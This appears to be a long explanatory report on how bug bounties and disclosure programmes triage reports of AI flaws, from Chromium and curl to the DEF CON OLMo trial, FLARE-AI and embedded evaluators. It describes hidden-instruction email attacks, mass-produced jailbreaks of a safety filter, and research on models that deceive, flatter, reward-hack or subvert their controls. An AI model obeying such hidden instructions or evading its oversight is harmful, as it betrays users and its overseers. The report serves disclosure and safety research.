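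Using AI doesn't make a report invalid, but Chromium gives AI-written reports lower priority and tells engineers to skip most of the prose and look for the code. They check the references, then look over the proof of concept without running it and examine any stack trace, which records the functions a program was running when it failed. If a report has neither a simple, plausible proof of concept nor a credible stack trace, they may close it "out of hand".

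This procedure suits memory errors, where a model can describe a convincing series of steps that the program could never take. A real memory error usually causes a crash that an engineer can examine. A design flaw may leave no such trace, because the program does what its developers intended. The white-text attack on the imaginary email assistant wouldn't crash anything, so its reporter would have to rely on the malicious message and a log of the results. Those should pass Chromium's test if they look plausible, but an essay about the same weakness would not.

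### What happens to sincere proposals

The twenty-page training plan for the email assistant has several features on Chromium's list. It is long, explains its reasoning, and describes a weakness in general terms without an attack. It would match the list more closely if its author had used a chatbot to improve the English.

AI-written reports probably haven't changed the outcome for the plan much. Chromium already expected evidence from every reporter, and the AI companies' bounties had no clear place for such a proposal. But an analyst who might once have read a few pages out of curiosity now has instructions, and a good reason, to stop sooner.

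The change matters more for reports that fall between a bare proposal and a working attack. A researcher might understand how two features of an AI assistant could combine to expose private mail but lack the paid account needed to test them. An analyst with access to both features could test the idea if they had time, but with a long queue they are more likely to ask for proof or close the report.

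This could exclude some of the work that people still do better than AI. HackerOne's Kara Sprague told Zorz that AI is less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. In a HackerOne survey, 72% of researchers named flaws in business logic as their fastest-growing category. These flaws often need more explanation than memory errors, though researchers can still demonstrate most with a test account.

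Preventive ideas are harder to prove. In September, Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a serious use-after-free flaw in curl, the kind of error that MiraclePtr guards against in Chromium. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code. Besides fixing it, curl's developers are continuing to replace the internal references that cause such errors with identifiers that the program looks up when needed, which is slightly slower but safer. An outsider who thought of this change years ago would have had the same difficulty as one who proposed MiraclePtr, but could have suggested it to curl in public as ordinary development work, which a customer of a closed AI product can't do for that product.

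The same case is also a good argument for strict filters. Tong supplied a complete, reproducible demonstration, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought forward its next release. If the team had been reading speculative reports that day, curl's users might have waited longer for the fix. Asking for evidence is fairer than guessing who used AI, because an unknown researcher with a working demonstration gets the same chance as a famous one.

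But the evidence has to be hard to fake. Models also write proofs of concept that contain no real attack, and Nextcloud's screenshots mainly show that somebody made an effort. The bounty platform YesWeHack released a tool that checks AI-assisted reports for missing evidence before researchers submit them. In *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code* (2026), pwnii warns that analysts will reject claims that include nothing they can verify. Tools like this should improve honest reports, but they could also make reports with no real finding look more convincing.

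Akamai worried that closing curl's bounty would discourage contributors and encourage other companies to close theirs, leaving fewer resources for finding flaws. Others did close theirs, though not necessarily because of curl. The fear about contributors looks exaggerated so far, since curl received more and better vulnerability reports after it stopped paying. But the number of vulnerability reports doesn't measure how many people gave up on sending thoughtful criticism of a design.

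### Has anyone measured wrongful rejections?

No programme discussed here has published an estimate of how often it closes a report that it should have accepted. The share of reports confirmed can't provide one, because it leaves out valid reports that staff misjudged. Anthropic's reversal over Rehberger's report and Google's over its public keys show that such mistakes happen, but two cases aren't enough to estimate how often. Both researchers also had strong evidence and an audience, so their cases were more likely than most to get a second look.

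Outsiders could start with curl. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project publishes every report after dealing with it, including the invalid ones. Since October, anyone can also challenge a public decision that a report describes no vulnerability, and the maintainers will reconsider if the argument is convincing.

A company that keeps its reports private could have a second team re-examine a random sample of closed reports. If the team checked 200 and found no mistakes, the company could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1.5%. A company that closes 5,000 reports a year could still be wrongly rejecting up to 75 of them, so it would need a larger sample to rule out a serious problem.

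Even a perfect audit of this kind would miss good design proposals, because closing them is correct under the current rules. To find them, a company would need to show a sample of rejected proposals to its product engineers, or check a year or two later whether it had made the suggested changes anyway.

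## Should programmes accept flaws that no single fix can close?

Some researchers think the rules are too narrow. They want AI companies to accept reports of harmful or unexpected model behaviour even when no attacker is involved and no single change could fix it. A company can accept such a report without paying for it, and the case for accepting more reports is stronger than the case for paying for more of them.

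The imaginary email assistant that praises every draft is a good test case because its developer would probably have to retrain the model to change this behaviour.

### Why vendors say no

Piao and colleagues sorted their 264 vendors by how they treated AI flaws. Only 46 explained how to report them. Another 115 didn't mention them, and 103 rejected them or had no reporting channel.

Vendors that mentioned AI flaws disagreed most about model output. The researchers counted ten policies that accepted reports of harmful or insecure output and twelve that excluded them. Only one policy accepted reports of hallucinations, while six excluded them.

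Vendors seldom give the lack of a single fix as their official reason for excluding a flaw. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the flaw, while eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said nobody could reproduce it reliably, and four considered the risk low. Better evidence could answer some of the more common objections. For example, a researcher who tries the assistant on 200 drafts can show how often it flatters people.

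Reward size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for other flaws. Nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents. Most concerned content safety, whereas the vendors concentrated on technical flaws. The comparison may exaggerate the mismatch, because many of the incidents were reported by journalists and users, who are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen model. Still, the comparison suggests that bounties exclude much of what the public complains about.

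### Judging a model by its documentation

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes asking instead whether a report describes a "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The term replaces "vulnerability" in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells a vendor about a vulnerability privately and gives it time to respond before publishing.

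The developer first publishes an extended model card, a document that describes what the model is for and how well it should work. The developer of a malware detector, for example, might promise a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. The card also lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year.

A reporter then submits sample inputs and outputs that the model shouldn't have produced, and explains how they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the card covers it. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential evidence from the developer. Under Microsoft's bounty, by contrast, Microsoft makes the final decision.

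The statistical check is necessary because every model makes some mistakes. Suppose the email assistant's developer promises that the assistant will obey no more than 1% of hidden instructions. A researcher submits 500 test emails, and the assistant obeyed the hidden instructions in 20 of them. That rate of 4% would seem to break the promise. But if the researcher tested 5,000 emails and submitted only the batch that contained all 20 failures, the rate across all the tests was 0.4%, which is within the promised limit.

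Cattell and colleagues make a similar point about spam filters. A report of one missed spam email is of little use, and even thousands of such reports might lead only to new training data. A simple method for getting past the filter is much more valuable.

Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm was an early attempt to pay for reports of this general kind. One badly cropped photograph could be an ordinary mistake, so showing bias requires comparing many photographs. The pattern need not come from a missing line of code.

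The proposal's weak point is the model card, because a developer who promises very little in it is unlikely to violate it. Cattell and colleagues consider the card for one model from the French company Mistral too sparse for their process. To address this, they propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, whatever the developer intended. They do not specify how many people are enough, and usually only the developer knows how many people use a model for a given purpose.

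### The DEF CON trial

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of flaw disclosure at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. The organisers made the documentation deliberately ambitious to give the hackers plenty of claims to disprove. A panel assessed whether each reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation.

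Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports, about as many as Google's security engineers triage in a week. The organisers paid $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside.

One participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that the documentation seemed to support legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. Within two days, the panel changed the model card to exclude legal advice, without changing the model. An ordinary bounty would probably have closed the report as a hallucination.

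The organisers think the new wording will make it much less likely that responsible users repeat two earlier incidents, in which lawyers gave courts cases that chatbots had invented. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer who doesn't check whether a case exists is unlikely to read a model card. A change to the documentation is more useful to companies that build products on the model, because they have a reason to read it.

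Most submissions to the trial tried to get past the filter, and while processing them the panel discovered that the organisers had set it up too permissively. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, although it could have inserted a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reports reflected this choice, but none identified it. Jailbreaks that look like endless separate problems can therefore share a fixable cause, but staff will find it only if they look at the reports together.

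### Checking, counting and paying

Each report was a scientific argument, so judging it was like a small peer review. The panel saved time by doing the quickest checks first, and it sent most submissions back at the first stage because their flaws were insignificant. Participants could then improve their reports with help from staff in the room. Staff would find it hard to give that much help online.

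Some of the work could be automated. Cattell and colleagues want the reporter's samples in a standard format so the developer can rerun them. That would work well for hidden instructions, because software can check whether the assistant sent an email. Flattery is harder to check, since a person has to decide whether the praise was deserved.

But staff needn't read everything. Suppose a researcher submits 200 answers and marks 150 of them as undeserved praise. An analyst reads 20 chosen at random and agrees with the researcher about 15. If the analyst would have agreed about only 40% of the full set, the chance of agreeing about 15 or more in the sample would be less than one in 600. The check might take an hour or two, which is reasonable for a report that has passed the earlier stages.

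The panel had more trouble with rewards. At first it wanted evidence of systematic failure, which frustrated a security engineer who kept submitting single jailbreaks. It then introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants began to mass-produce jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

The security engineer was annoyed again but learned to build a systematic case, and eventually earned $2,350. About $350 of that apparently came from small rewards, and the rest from two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the small rewards. They recommend that companies keep some recognition for single examples but limit it. A language model can now write hundreds of plausible reports in a day, so a company would need to set a very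 low limit, or could offer public credit instead of cash.

The higher standard also helps with duplicates. If a report has to show that the filter fails on a whole class of requests, fifty prompts that show the same failure are evidence for one report, and staff don't have to decide whether each is a separate discovery. Duplicates can still be hard to judge, because two researchers may break the same promise by exploiting different weaknesses. A public list of accepted reports, which McGregor and colleagues also suggest, would at least let people see what others have already found.

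### Flaws that need retraining

A company can't promise to fix a flattering assistant by a certain date, and retraining may not work. That is a good reason to be careful about deadlines, but not a reason to refuse the report.

Cattell and colleagues suggest that the developer add the reporter's samples to its own tests and rerun them periodically, even after the problem seems to have gone. This suits flaws that return after further training, which Google's staff had seen happen. A company could close the report once it had confirmed the pattern, added the test and documented the limitation. Reporters would then get an answer within weeks, even if the training team took a year to address the flaw.

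The developer might train the model to pass those particular tests. If the 200 drafts become training data, the assistant may learn to criticise them but still praise other people's. The developer should keep some of the drafts out of training or ask the reporter for new ones later.

Payment is harder to arrange because the value of the report depends partly on what the developer does with it. A modest reward for a confirmed pattern would avoid that problem, since staff would be paying for the measurement rather than a fix.

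### One form for several companies

Models from different developers often share weaknesses, so a researcher may need to report the same flaw several times. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

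The forms also vary a lot, as a selection shows.

| Form | What it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (content report) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
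| FLARE-AI | All flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

FLARE-AI is the researchers' own open-source form. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form doesn't accept such material because even possessing it can be illegal. The later questions depend on the reporter's answers. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases.

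The form applies some ideas from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors that called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes and shared coordination. FLARE-AI takes its unrestricted definition of a flaw from that paper. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends similar coordination centres, where a developer could subscribe to all reports tagged with its model's name.

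A broad definition would let in some design criticism that bounties reject. Longpre and colleagues define a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. "The assistant can email strangers without asking" seems to fit, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack. The twenty-page training plan still doesn't fit, because it describes a remedy, but its author could report the weakness that the plan is meant to fix.

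Easier reporting could also bring in even more poor reports. If someone sends a false report to 12 companies and each spends half an hour on it, the report wastes six hours of staff time. A coordinator that checked each report once and passed on only the plausible ones would save most of that time, but somebody would have to pay the coordinator. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers but left its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research.

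### Letting a third party set the standard

A developer that writes its own model card decides what counts as a flaw. In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Patrick Levermore considered an alternative in which a third party would define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reward people who got a model to cross them. Levermore expected a well-resourced trial to cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time.

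Levermore suggested that company-run bounties use open contests with a panel of judges, or private invitations for trusted researchers. The biology bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI now run resemble the second format. They also share its main restriction, which is that an unknown researcher with a good finding must be admitted to the programme before submitting it.

Prize money would probably attract enough participants. Levermore's summary, *AI Safety Bounties*, estimates that ordinary bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. The DEF CON trial attracted about one for every $20, though many hackers were already at the conference.

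Levermore wasn't confident that safety bounties would remain worthwhile as AI improved. At some point, the risk of an accident, or of spreading harmful knowledge, might outweigh the benefits of inviting the public to test dangerous models. This is a strong objection to paying for demonstrations of biological or cyber capabilities, but it carries little weight for reports of models flattering users or giving bad legal advice. A company could keep testing on the dangerous subjects private and accept reports on the rest from anyone.

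### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't demonstrate some flaws because the evidence is inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other flaws are in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

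In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

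Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), include METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which sounds much broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check whether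 it supports the conclusions.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is plausible for a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. A report on an assistant that flatters users would contain fewer such secrets and might need fewer redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

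Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

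OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge, but praised the choice of partners and welcomed OpenAI's decision to do it voluntarily.

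Embedded evaluators could handle some system-level flaws better than any bounty. They could check whether a developer's own tests would have caught the flattering assistant, and compare the model before and after retraining, which outsiders usually can't do. They would also be well placed to re-examine a sample of rejected reports. But the companies choose a few organisations and agree with them on what to study, so embedded evaluation can't replace a public channel where anyone else can report a finding.

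### Do companies have to accept these reports?

The closest legal duties mostly concern security vulnerabilities. Cattell and colleagues listed several in 2024. In the European Union, the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up disclosure processes, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. In the United States, civilian government agencies and many federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies, and the Food and Drug Administration includes disclosure in its guidance for medical devices.

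Some AI companies may fall under these rules because of what they sell or whom they sell it to. Even those companies could probably comply with a channel that accepts reports of missing ownership checks but rejects every complaint about a model's flattery.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act deals with AI more directly, but it requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk systems, not to accept reports from the public. An incident has already caused harm, so a warning about a weakness that nobody has exploited wouldn't normally count. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, although some organisations that receive its reports can forward them to the authorities.

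Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that the US Congress had encouraged companies to offer bug bounties and protect security researchers, but had not done the same for AI safety research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, adds a voluntary pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge covers chosen auditors and doesn't oblige either company to read a report from a customer.
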